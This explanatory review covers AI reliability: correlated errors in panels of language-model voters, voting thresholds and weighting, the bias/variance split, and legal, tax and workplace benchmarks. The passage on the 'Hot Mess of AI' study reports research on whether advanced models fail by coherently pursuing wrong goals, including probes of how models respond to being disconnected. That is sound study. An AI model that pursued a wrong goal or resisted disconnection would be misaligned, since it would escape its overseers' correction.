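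Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, built a model of such panels and tested it with 28 language models. The language models accepted or rejected items in four tasks: checking facts, checking solutions to mathematics problems, reviewing code and screening out common misconceptions. Each voted four times on each of 1,557 items, for a total of 174,384 votes.

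In the simplest version of their theory, each voter's judgment on an item is the sum of a component that all voters share and a private one. Both vary from item to item according to a bell curve. The latent correlation, ρ, is the fraction of the variance that comes from the shared component. In a very large panel the private components cancel, so, as in the theorem from *Odds Law*, the majority is wrong whenever the shared component pushes each voter's chance of being right below one half. If each voter is right with probability p, this happens on a fraction

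Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

of items, where Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below x and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation.

Models from different families had an average latent correlation of about 0.6. At that correlation, an unlimited panel of voters who are each right 80% of the time would still be wrong 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one voter. The 14% comes from dividing Φ⁻¹(0.8), which is 0.84, by the square root of 0.6, which is 0.77. This gives 1.09, and 14% of the bell curve lies below −1.09. At a latent correlation of 0.2, the panel would be wrong only 3% of the time.

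A latent correlation is larger than the correlation between the votes. For voters that are 80% accurate, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 between votes, close to the 0.391 that Kohli measured on a different task.

Sampling one model repeatedly was even less useful. The median latent correlation between its votes was 1.00, so they were nearly identical, and taking the majority of three votes barely reduced errors. Each vote was a single accept-or-reject verdict, whereas slips in PaLM's calculations could lead to many different wrong answers.

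A simple majority is also not always the best rule. Accepting a faulty program may cost far more than sending a good one back for another look, in which case it makes sense to require more than half the votes. Li and Hai measure the loss as

share of good items rejected + κ × share of bad items accepted

where κ is the ratio of bad items to good ones, multiplied by the cost of accepting a bad item relative to that of rejecting a good one. Suppose five independent voters each approve 80% of good items and 25% of bad ones, and the two kinds are equally common.

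| Votes needed to accept | Good items accepted | Bad items accepted | Loss if both mistakes cost the same | Loss if accepting a bad item costs four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 99% | 37% | 0.37 | 1.48 |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 10% | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 2% | 0.28 | 0.33 |

A majority vote is best when accepting a bad item and rejecting a good one are equally harmful. If accepting a bad item is four times as harmful, requiring four votes for acceptance is better. If rejecting a good item is ten times as harmful, the best threshold is two votes.

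Requiring unanimous approval gives less protection when voters' errors are correlated. If each of five voters approves a bad item 25% of the time, all five would approve it only about 0.1% of the time if they voted independently, but 25% of the time if they always voted alike. Correlation can also differ between good and bad items. If bad items tend to fool the voters together, unanimous approval may be a weaker sign of quality than it appears.

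To test the theory, Li and Hai estimated error rates and correlations from half of the items and chose thresholds for the other half. Majority voting had a loss of 60.25. Thresholds that accounted for costs but assumed independence reduced the loss to 52.50, and including the correlations reduced it to 50.77. Most of the gain therefore came from accounting for costs, although including the correlations changed the chosen threshold in about 41% of cases.

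The choice of threshold matters in the same way when the voters are databases. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests tools for detecting invented citations, including a program that looked up each reference in several databases. When the program flagged every reference missing from at least one database, it wrongly flagged 72.9% of genuine references. When it flagged only those missing from all of them, the figure fell to 4.9%, but it caught fewer invented references.

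### Disagreement in a good panel

A user who consults several models sees how the votes split but not which side is right. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie calculate how often an ideal panel of independent and equally competent advisers will visibly disagree. The definition of a visible split is at least two votes on each side, so a lone dissenter does not count. If each of K advisers is right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, the probability of such a split is

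1 − q^(K−1) × (Kp + q) − p^(K−1) × (Kq + p)

The subtracted terms cover the cases where at most one adviser is right or at most one is wrong. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but the user still sees a split about 61% of the time. As the panel grows, a correct majority and a visible split both become nearly certain.

With less accurate advisers, the split becomes the more likely of the two even in small panels, at 6 advisers who are each right 60% of the time or 14 who are each right 70% of the time. A designer who wants users to trust a large panel therefore has to explain why its members disagree, even if the panel works perfectly.

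The margin of the vote still matters. When 14 independent advisers with 70% accuracy vote, the majority is right about 94% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 split. Users who become less confident after a narrow vote are therefore responding sensibly.

Real panels often have the opposite problem of too little disagreement. Kohli's nine judges were right about 68% of the time on average and agreed unanimously on 32% of the sentence pairs. If the judges had been independent and every pair equally difficult, they would have been unanimous on only about 3%. Easy pairs explain some of the extra agreement, so Sasahara and colleagues recommend allowing for difficulty before treating a lack of dissent as evidence of shared errors.

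### Giving better voters more weight

One response to weak polls is to give more reliable voters more weight. If voters are independent and there are two options, the best weight for a voter who is right with probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). A voter with 90% accuracy then gets about 5.4 times the weight of one with 60% accuracy, and a voter with 50% accuracy gets no weight.

It is difficult to estimate how accurate each voter is without knowing the answers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Weaver that does this. A language model first writes many candidate answers to a question, and other models score each one. Weaver converts the scores into yes-or-no votes, discards the least useful voters and estimates the accuracy of the rest from how often they agree.

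A simplified example shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose three voters are right with probabilities a, b and c, whether the candidate is good or bad, and make their errors independently. The first two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives (2a − 1)(2b − 1). If the first and second voters agree 74% of the time, the first and third 58%, and the second and third 56%, the products for the three pairs are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.64. If the first voter does better than chance, a is 90%, b is 80% and c is 60%.

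Weaver used 33 models to score candidate answers from Llama 3.3 70B and reached an average accuracy of 87.7% on reasoning and mathematics tests. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an improvement of 13.5% over majority voting. Weaver needs the correct answers to about 1% of the test questions to estimate how often the candidates are right. It also assumes that the scoring models err independently of one another, given whether a candidate is correct. If several models make the same mistakes, their frequent agreement can lead Weaver to overestimate their accuracy.

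In Kohli's experiment, a similar method, which estimates accuracy from patterns of agreement, lowered the nine judges' score from 72.0% to 70.7%. Weighting the judges by their true accuracy on other items raised the original score only to 72.2%. Each judge was right between 64% and 72% of the time, so there was little reason to favour one over another. The success rates of Weaver's scoring models differed by as much as 37.5 points, which left much more room for weighting to help.

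Weak voters can still make the combined result worse. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a program that learned to combine nine assessments scored 52%, while the best single checker scored 59%. A model's confidence is also a poor substitute for measured accuracy when weighting votes. Althoubi tried confidence weighting in 280 combinations of method, test and model, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) reports that weighting sampled answers by the probability the model gave them worked worse than counting them equally.

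### Using the correlations

A panel could also give less weight to voters who repeat one another's mistakes. Kohli tried this with a method from finance that combines investments so that they are unlikely to lose value together. On a test of which of two replies is better, the method closed about 21% of the gap between the real panel and one whose voters err independently. On another test, it did worse than a plain majority vote. Estimating the correlations between voters' errors accurately requires many questions with known answers, and small errors in the estimates can produce bad weights.

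A less ambitious use of known answers is to choose between voting rules. Hossain and colleagues found that errors shared by the whole panel need a different correction from errors shared by a small group of judges. They therefore tested each rule on a small set of trusted examples before using it, which helped them avoid unsuitable rules. Like Li and Hai's thresholds, this works only if the trusted examples resemble the questions the panel will face.

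None of these methods can separate the right answer from a mistake if both produce the same pattern of votes. Telling them apart then requires information other than the votes.

### Adding a verifier

With a verifier, a right answer only has to appear once among the samples. According to Saad-Falcon and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B can match Llama 3.1 70B on some mathematics tests if a perfect verifier picks from its answers. Proof checkers in mathematics and good test suites in programming come close to this ideal.

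An imperfect verifier may help much less, especially when right answers are rare. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are right, and a verifier accepts all the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Only about 34% of the accepted answers will be right. To raise that to 98%, the verifier would have to accept no more than one wrong answer in a thousand.

For questions that no program can check, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest searching for evidence, asking a person or training a separate verifier on examples with known answers. They also propose using the models' predictions of consensus to flag questions on which the models are likely to share an error. A less demanding check is to consult another model. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) describes a system for detecting false statements that consults a second model only when the first model's repeated answers are inconclusive. This saves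 computation, but the second model may never check a mistake that the first repeats every time.

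## Random and systematic error as models grow

If a language model is asked the same question ten times and gives the same wrong answer each time, its error is bias, whereas if the wrong answers are scattered, much of the error is variance. Averaging the answers reduces variance but not bias, so the reliability claim depends partly on which kind of error shrinks as models grow.

The Brier score, a standard measure of error, puts numbers on the split. For a question with four options, write each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others. The error is the sum of the squared differences from the correct list, which is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one. Then average the ten lists. The squared distance between this average and the correct list is the bias term, and the average squared distance between the individual answers and their average is the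 variance:

average error = bias² + variance

In the table, A is the right answer.

| Ten answers | Bias² | Variance | Average error | Variance's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0% |
| A three times, B seven times | 0.98 | 0.42 | 1.40 | 30% |
| B four times, C and D three times each | 1.34 | 0.66 | 2.00 | 33% |
| A four times, B, C and D twice each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 60% |

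Scattered answers can still be heavily biased, as they are when the model never chooses A. Unlike averaging, a majority vote can increase the error. With seven votes for B, it raises the error from 1.40 to 2.00.

### Measuring how models fail

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this split to language models. They wanted to know whether advanced AI systems are more likely to fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. Their measure, which they call incoherence, is the share of the total error that comes from variance, over a whole set of questions:

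incoherence = sum of the variances / sum of the errors

A value of 0 means the model makes the same errors on every run, and a value of 1 means all its error comes from inconsistency.

Most of the multiple-choice results use the loss instead of squared distance to measure error. The bias term is then −log p, where p is the probability that the model's average prediction gives to the right answer. This average is a geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The variance term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, between the average prediction and the individual ones. The Brier score gave similar results.

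Statisticians usually measure variance by training a model several times, much as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared separately trained networks. Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and varied only the random sampling and, on some tests, the example questions in the prompt. If noisy estimates inside the network caused the same error on every run, that error could count as bias. Their results are therefore good evidence about how reliable the answers are, but poor evidence about whether layers average those estimates.

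The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were leading reasoning models in the summer of 2025, and the open Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The tests included GPQA, which has difficult science questions, MMLU, which covers general knowledge, and SWE-bench, in which a model fixes bugs in real software. The researchers also asked the models how they would respond to situations such as being disconnected. Each model answered each question at least 30 times. On SWE-bench, the researchers recorded which of a task's software tests passed on each run, so failing the same test every time counted as bias.

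### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

When Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how much the models wrote before answering, incoherence rose with length across all the models and tasks. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions the model took. However, models write more on difficult questions and also get more of them wrong. One commenter called the result trivial for this reason.

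A second comparison partly addresses that objection. For each GPQA question, the researchers split a model's answers at the median reasoning length. The longer half was substantially more incoherent, even though its accuracy was similar. The same was true of SWE-bench runs with more actions.

This still doesn't show that writing more causes inconsistency. A model may write more because it has already started reasoning in an unusual way. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suggest that a larger budget may give a model more chances to notice and correct its mistakes.

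### What happens as models grow

To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group, and improved fastest on the hardest questions. Bias fell at a similar rate in all groups, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions than on easy ones. As the models grew, their errors on easy questions became more consistent, while on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy.

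Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 models did not become more incoherent on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did.

Scale reduced both kinds of error, but by different amounts. On easy questions, a growing share of the remaining errors were ones the model repeated, which asking again cannot fix. On hard questions, larger models were more accurate but not reliably more consistent in their errors. In Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' separately trained networks, shared errors shrank faster than removable ones.

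Hägele and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch to see the effect of size under controlled conditions. The models had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters. Their task was to find the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl that curves 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another. A hand-written program produced 20,000 routes towards the bottom, each with 4,096 small steps. From these routes, the transformers learned to read a position as a string of digits and write the next step in the same form.

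The researchers then started each transformer from 4,096 different points and let it take 2,048 steps on its own, so an early mistake changed where every later step began. Bias measured how far the final positions were, on average, from the bottom, and variance measured how widely they spread around their average. Both generally fell as the networks grew, but bias fell much faster, so variance made up a larger share of the error. In this sense the larger transformers were more incoherent, even though they followed the correct route for longer and ended closer to the bottom.

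The researchers interpret this as the transformers learning the right objective before learning to reach it reliably. But the transformers always chose their most likely next token, so the variance in this experiment came from different starting points. It is not directly comparable with the variance of a chatbot that gives several answers to the same question.

### How averaging changes the split

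If a group of E independent answers has its probabilities averaged, the expected error is

bias² + variance / E

For the model that chose A three times and B seven times, averaging ten answers lowers the error from 1.40 to about 1.02. Averaging more answers can lower it further, but not below 0.98.

Hägele and colleagues checked this with o4-mini on GPQA. They had the model answer each question 320 times, giving a probability for each option, and averaged the answers in groups of up to 32. As expected, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, so a group of 32 had about 3% of the variance of a single answer, while bias did not change.

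Averaging suits questions better than actions. A program can collect 32 answers before showing one to a user, but an agent that has deleted a file or sent a payment often cannot undo it and try again. Incoherence was highest on long runs of actions, where averaging is hardest to use.

### The dispute over incoherence

The essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that incoherence is a ratio, the share of error that comes from variance, and so doesn't measure how much error there is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfectly incoherent while making hardly any errors, and a broken model that always gives the same answer would be perfectly coherent.

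The ratio can also rise while both kinds of error fall. Suppose a small and a large model each answer the same question many times, and whenever they are wrong they choose the same wrong option.

| | Right answers | Bias² | Variance | Average error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 10% | 1.620 | 0.180 | 1.80 | 10% |
| Large model | 95% | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.10 | 95% |

The large model's average error is one-eighteenth of the small model's and its variance is about half, yet its incoherence is far higher. This is because incoherence, the variance divided by the average error, always equals accuracy in this example. If p is the probability of a right answer, the variance is 2p(1 − p) and the average error is 2(1 − p), so their ratio is p.

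Across many questions, accuracy does not determine incoherence. A model that answers 95 questions correctly every time and gives the same wrong answer to each of the other five every time is 95% accurate and has zero incoherence. The Qwen3 models' incoherence fell on easy questions while their accuracy improved, so incoherence is not just a measure of accuracy. But a rise in incoherence alone is not enough to show that a model has become less dependable.

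Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that the ratio is meant to describe what errors look like, not how often they occur. AI companies already work hard to reduce total error, and the open question is what form the remaining failures will take. On this view, the critic's nearly perfect model would be a good outcome, because any wrong goal it pursued would probably change from one run to the next. Hägele and colleagues make the same distinction in their revised summary, where they state that total error, bias and variance all fall with scale.

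The two sides also interpret the results on model size differently. The critical essay points out that, for Gemma 3, incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein counts the small transformers and an earlier opinion survey as further evidence that more capable systems can be more incoherent, but concedes that the relationship is complex. The survey adds little, since it had only 15 participants, and some of them ranked people, animals, companies and AI models by how well a single goal explained their behaviour, not by whether they gave the same wrong answer twice.

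Some of the disagreement was over the word "incoherence". In the discussion below the essay, one of the researchers agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they studied. Another commenter noted that random behaviour is sometimes the best strategy, as in games where a predictable player loses.

Even genuine inconsistency can have several causes, and the ratio doesn't distinguish between them. An agent might lose track of an early instruction during a long task, never look up a fact it needed, or have all the relevant information and weigh it badly. Each problem calls for a different remedy. Researchers could tell them apart by repeating the instruction just before the decision or prompting the agent to gather more information first.

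### Easy questions, answered every time

Inconsistency matters even when a model is nearly always right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

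The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and 100% when one success in four attempts was enough. But when they had to answer every variant in a family correctly on every attempt, they passed only 85.8% of the families on average, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

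To pass a family, a model must get all 16 answers right, across four attempts at each of four variants. If errors were independent and spread evenly over the exam, a model that was right 97% of the time would pass only about 61% of families. The best models passed many more than that, so their errors must have been concentrated in certain families. A model that is right 97% of the time overall and perfect on 86% of families is right only about 79% of the time on the rest.

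These errors are partly random and partly systematic. The models sometimes get the difficult families right, so a majority vote could correct many slips, but a particular variant might still fool them most of the time. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of the errors and miscounted objects 23%.

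Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This deliberately selects weak spots, including intermittent ones. The exam is therefore good for finding unreliable abilities, but its scores do not show how often models fail on everyday questions in general.

### The same average, different errors

A model's average score does not show how its errors are distributed. Suppose two models each score 90% on a test of 100 questions, so a developer who ran the test once would have no reason to prefer either. One always gets the same ten questions wrong, while the other has a 10% chance of getting any question wrong. Taking the majority of three answers to each question leaves the first model at 90% and raises the second to about 97%.

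An AI agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on another, which a single score does not show. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 of them at least once but only 12 every time, and the average run passed 19.3% of the tasks. In a related test of several models on 50 tasks, the share of tasks whose score changed between runs ranged from 18% to 46%. The average score barely moved because the rises and falls largely cancelled out.

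A model that fails a task on every attempt can still fail in different ways. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of a set of analytical tasks and counted an attempt as successful only if every decision was right. On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once on 54% and every time on 31%. On another group of 18, it never succeeded, but its partial scores varied more between attempts than they did on the first group.

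A user can detect variance without knowing the right answer by asking again and seeing whether the reply changes. Bias is like an error shared by a whole panel, and the user can detect it only by comparing the reply with outside information.

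## Reliability on specialised and high-stakes questions

A lawyer's question about a filing deadline often has one right answer that few people have written about, and a mistake can be expensive. Such questions test the reliability claim where it matters most, but they offer little evidence about how models compute or whether scale explains their performance.

If a model's answers were pooled estimates from the people who wrote its training text, a user could predict when to trust them. Scattered mistakes would cancel on subjects that thousands of writers had covered mostly correctly, but the model would repeat popular misconceptions. It would have almost nothing to pool for a fact that appears only once or twice, though it would still have learned from many similar sentences what an answer should look like. Legal texts are full of phrases such as "under Article 12 of this law", so a model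 can produce a plausible article number without having learned the right one.

Repeating a misconception and inventing an article number are different failures. *Innovation* (2026) describes a theoretical framework by Kalai and Vempala in which a fact is any statement contained in the source documents. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only when it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, so repeating a myth found there does not count. A web search might expose the invented article number but seem to confirm the myth.

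However, Abreu and colleagues found in experiments with simulated experts that a model can do well on a subject that few people write about if those few know it well.

### Colombian law from memory

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, by Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, tests fifteen models on 1,042 questions from ten areas of law. Law students and the project's legal team wrote the questions, and specialists reviewed them and edited 93% at least once. The set has 305 multiple-choice questions with four options, 682 short-answer questions, and 55 that describe a case and ask for a legal analysis. The models answered from memory, without web access or other tools.

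Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions ranged from 57.7% for Cohere's Command R to 90.5% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. No model averaged above 0.451 out of 1 for correctness on the written answers.

That score is not the share of answers that were right. Two language models compared each answer with one written by an expert, and the score combined two measures:

0.75 × F1 + 0.25 × similarity in meaning

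F1 is a standard measure that penalises both missing and extra claims. Suppose the expert's answer is a single fact, and a model states that fact along with four other claims. The model has included the whole expert answer, but only a fifth of its claims match it, so its F1 is 0.33. With a similarity of 0.8, the total is 0.45, even if the four other claims are true. The instructions for short answers specified three to five sentences, so extra claims may have lowered many scores.

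A legal expert, helped by two students who checked the citations, assessed 323 answers without knowing which model had written them. The team judged 41.8% useful to a practising lawyer, while a separate automatic grader accepted only 8.8%. Even 41.8% is low for legal advice, but no lawyers took the test, so the results don't show how well a professional would do from memory.

The pattern of errors partly fits the prediction about rare facts. On the short questions, the models averaged 0.51 when distinguishing two legal concepts, which textbooks often explain, but only 0.24 when naming the judge responsible for a decision. Four of the ten hardest written questions asked which article of a 2022 law on conciliation (settling disputes out of court) covered a certain point. Recent material may be missing from a model's training text, but that can't fully explain the errors, because the models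 did just as badly at naming the judge in a ruling from 2003.

Rarity doesn't explain all the weak results. Nearly every model scored lowest on the most complex short questions, which required reconciling conflicting rules or identifying the central legal problem in a case. The researchers did not measure how often each fact appeared in the training text, so the connection between errors and the number of writers is an inference.

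An automatic grader gave the models average scores of 0.73 to 0.82 for how directly they addressed the question, but relevance barely predicted correctness, with a correlation of only 0.08 across all 11,055 written answers. This may be because the form of a legal answer is common in training text even when its content is rare.

Citations had the same problem. In a sample of 350 questions, the models cited numbered laws, articles and rulings 5,140 times. About 53% of these citations were correct, 45% pointed to a real source that did not support the claim, and less than 2% referred to something that did not exist. Checking only that a cited law exists would catch about one bad citation in thirty. The share of correct citations ranged from 90% for GPT-5.4 to 23% for Nvidia's Nemotron 49B. GPT-5.4 was also the grader, but comparison with the human reviewers showed that it was harsher on its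 own answers than on the other models' answers.

### What the fifteen-model vote achieved

A majority vote among the fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the multiple-choice questions. The models' average accuracy was 74.6%, so the vote was nearly ten percentage points better than a model picked at random. It beat eleven of the fifteen models and lost to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2, the best of which scored 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, which is true for a user who already knew that these four were strong models and could have asked one of them instead.

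The vote was still far less accurate than an independent panel would have been. Fifteen independent voters who are each right 74.6% of the time would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time, even if every wrong vote went to the same option.

When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues take this as a sign of shared misconceptions. But chance could produce a fairly high figure, depending on how they calculated it. If the 87% is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model failed counts as 100%, and two models that picked at random among three wrong options would average 67%. The gap between the vote's result and the result expected from an independent panel is clearer evidence that the models' errors are correlated.

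At least one of the fifteen models chose the right option on 98.4% of the questions. Fifteen models guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 1 − 0.75^15 = 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% is therefore no evidence for the researchers' inference that the models collectively know the answers and that voting fails to extract them.

Unanimity was more informative. All fifteen models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five, so a unanimous answer was right at least 95% of the time. On the other 205 questions, the majority was right about 79% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 88%. The noisy-voters picture encourages users to trust any majority, which would often have misled them on this test.

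The test also made agreement look better than it might in practice, because each multiple-choice question listed the right answer among its options, which a real client's question does not. But some of the hardest questions were unfair. Two required a document that the models had not received, one depended on a recent court ruling, and another contained a contradictory answer option. Every model missed five questions, including one about the composition of Congress whose right answer was "none of the above".

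### Rare facts and declining to answer

A model that lacks a fact can still avoid an error by declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 difficult factual questions about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated system drew the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous ones. The models had no tools and were instructed to answer only if they were confident.

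Jackson and colleagues' main score adds one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, and gives nothing for a partly right answer or no answer. They express the average on a scale from −100 to 100. A program that refused every question would score zero. Only three models did better, so most gave more wrong answers than right ones.

They also report a "hallucination rate", which is the number of questions a model answered wrongly divided by the number it did not get right. The rate was 81% for GPT-5 and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model. The table converts their published results into approximate numbers of answers per 100 questions. Its last column leaves out partly right answers.

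| | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Score | Right when it gave a definite answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 | 44% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 5 | 54% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | −6 | 42% |

Haiku gave fewer than half as many wrong answers as GPT-5 because it declined far more often. When it answered, it was no more likely to be right. Its low hallucination rate is useful to someone who can look elsewhere when the model declines, but doesn't make the answers it gives trustworthy.

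These results date from November 2025, and newer models have since replaced all three. The questions were deliberately hard, so the scores do not measure how often models err on ordinary ones. For medicine, the evidence covers only recall of facts, such as how many arteries cross the rim of the pelvis in adult men, and not decisions such as which treatment to choose.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual way of testing models encourages them to guess. Most tests count right answers and penalise a wrong answer no more than a refusal. A model asked for a stranger's birthday has about one chance in 365 of earning a point if it guesses, and none if it admits it doesn't know.

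A penalty changes the best strategy. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs k points, and declining earns nothing. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when

p > k / (1 + k)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model should always answer. With the one-point penalty used by Jackson and colleagues, it should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong dose does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, that threshold rises to 90%. No single refusal rate is therefore ideal for every user.

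Better scoring would not remove all the errors. Kalai and colleagues show that training objectives would lead to some errors even if the training text contained none. Their analysis does not depend on the transformer or on next-word prediction, and it also covers models that reason or search. So when a model invents a rare fact, that is not evidence that its layers work by averaging.

Reasoning helps little when a question depends on a fact that the model never learned. In Jackson and colleagues' test, the older Llama 3.1 405B outscored Kimi K2 Thinking, although Kimi was stronger on general tests. This limit applies to recall rather than to reasoning from facts the model has.

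### Law professors who preferred the models

The results were very different when experts compared models with other experts. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, recruited sixteen contract-law professors from fourteen US law schools, who all taught from the same casebook. The professors wrote 40 questions of the kind students ask during office hours, and each answered some of them. They then compared 2,918 pairs of anonymous answers and chose the one in each pair that they would rather give a student.

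The models' answers beat the professors' answers 75.3% of the time, and every professor preferred the models' answers on average. The judges marked 3.5% of the models' answers as likely to mislead students or hinder their learning, compared with 12.1% of the professors' answers. The professors' individual rates varied greatly, however, from 1% for one to nearly 40% for another. The best professor did about as well as the models.

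The noisy-voters picture predicts some of this success, since many textbooks and websites explain US contract law. It also suggests that models should do worse when they have to apply the law to new facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did only slightly worse, winning 74% of comparisons on hypothetical disputes and 77% on questions about cases and statutes. This is only modest evidence of reasoning, because hypotheticals for first-year students often resemble one another, but it does not support the idea that the models were useful only for recall.

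The professors judged which answer they preferred, not whether each was correct. Longer answers tended to win, though length and other features of style did not fully explain the models' lead. Salinas and colleagues also chose short teaching questions, where a clear explanation matters a lot. But a clear explanation doesn't help a practising lawyer who needs an article number if the answer cites the wrong article.

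The two legal studies are compatible because the Colombian one compared models with written references and often required an exact fact, while the American one compared them with busy experts on a well-documented subject. The professors made their comparisons in August 2025, so they did not judge later models. When Salinas and colleagues afterwards used a language model as the judge, every newer model they tried also ranked above the professors.

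### Professional work beyond answering questions

Professional work often requires deciding what the question is. Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met that standard on any task. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of general ability.

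*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. They could not necessarily finish 65% of the work, because a person still has to find and fix every fault, and the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little output, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

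Astra made that mistake because it misread the evidence from its own experiment, not because it lacked knowledge or slipped at random. A vote might not have removed the error, since other models shown only the results might have drawn the same conclusion. Someone had to ask whether the experiment itself was at fault.

Current models can still help with some of Epoch's work, despite its results. Hong and colleagues had dropped a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models can do makes it more likely that they will fail all the rest. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) likewise chose very demanding tasks for *GDPx*, in fields including law, finance and biology, and the best model scored only 12%.

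Users who see the models as crude averages may dismiss them too quickly. Models of the same generation have proved famous theorems. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that simple errors and hallucinations no longer explain where the newest models fall short of people. This is one experienced user's impression rather than a measurement, but it fits Epoch's examples, in which poor judgement was a bigger problem than missing facts.

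The tests of memory can also make models look weaker than they are in normal use. A model that cannot recall that Article 28 of Colombia's 2022 conciliation law sets the requirements for conciliators can look it up if it has access to the text. But search does not guarantee a right answer. Magesh and colleagues (2025), cited by Manrique and colleagues, found that commercial legal tools with access to source documents still answered incorrectly 17–33% of the time. In the contract-law study, a system that could consult the casebook did no better against plain Gemini on questions the book answered than on other questions.

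### One deadline and four ways to check it

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents on tax work, opens with the case of Anna, who moved out of her US condo in August 2024. She wants to know whether selling in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. Under the usual rule, owners can exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale.

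For a sale in January 2027, the five years begin in January 2022. If Anna lived there from then until August 2024, she has about two years and seven months of residence, which is enough. An AI agent correctly told her that both dates met the requirement, but it did not mention that she would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027. If the sale fell through and the next buyer took too long, she could lose the exclusion.

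The agent might also have miscounted the months, remembered the wrong rule, or relied on a rule that had changed. The table compares four ways of checking its answer.

| Error | Second answer from the same model | Answer from another model | Text of the current rule | Tax expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional slip in counting months | Usually reveals it | Usually reveals it | Only if someone repeats the count | Usually reveals it |
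| Wrong rule recalled every time | No | If the other model knows the rule | Yes | Usually reveals it |
| Outdated rule that many websites repeat | No | Often not | Yes | If the expert is up to date |
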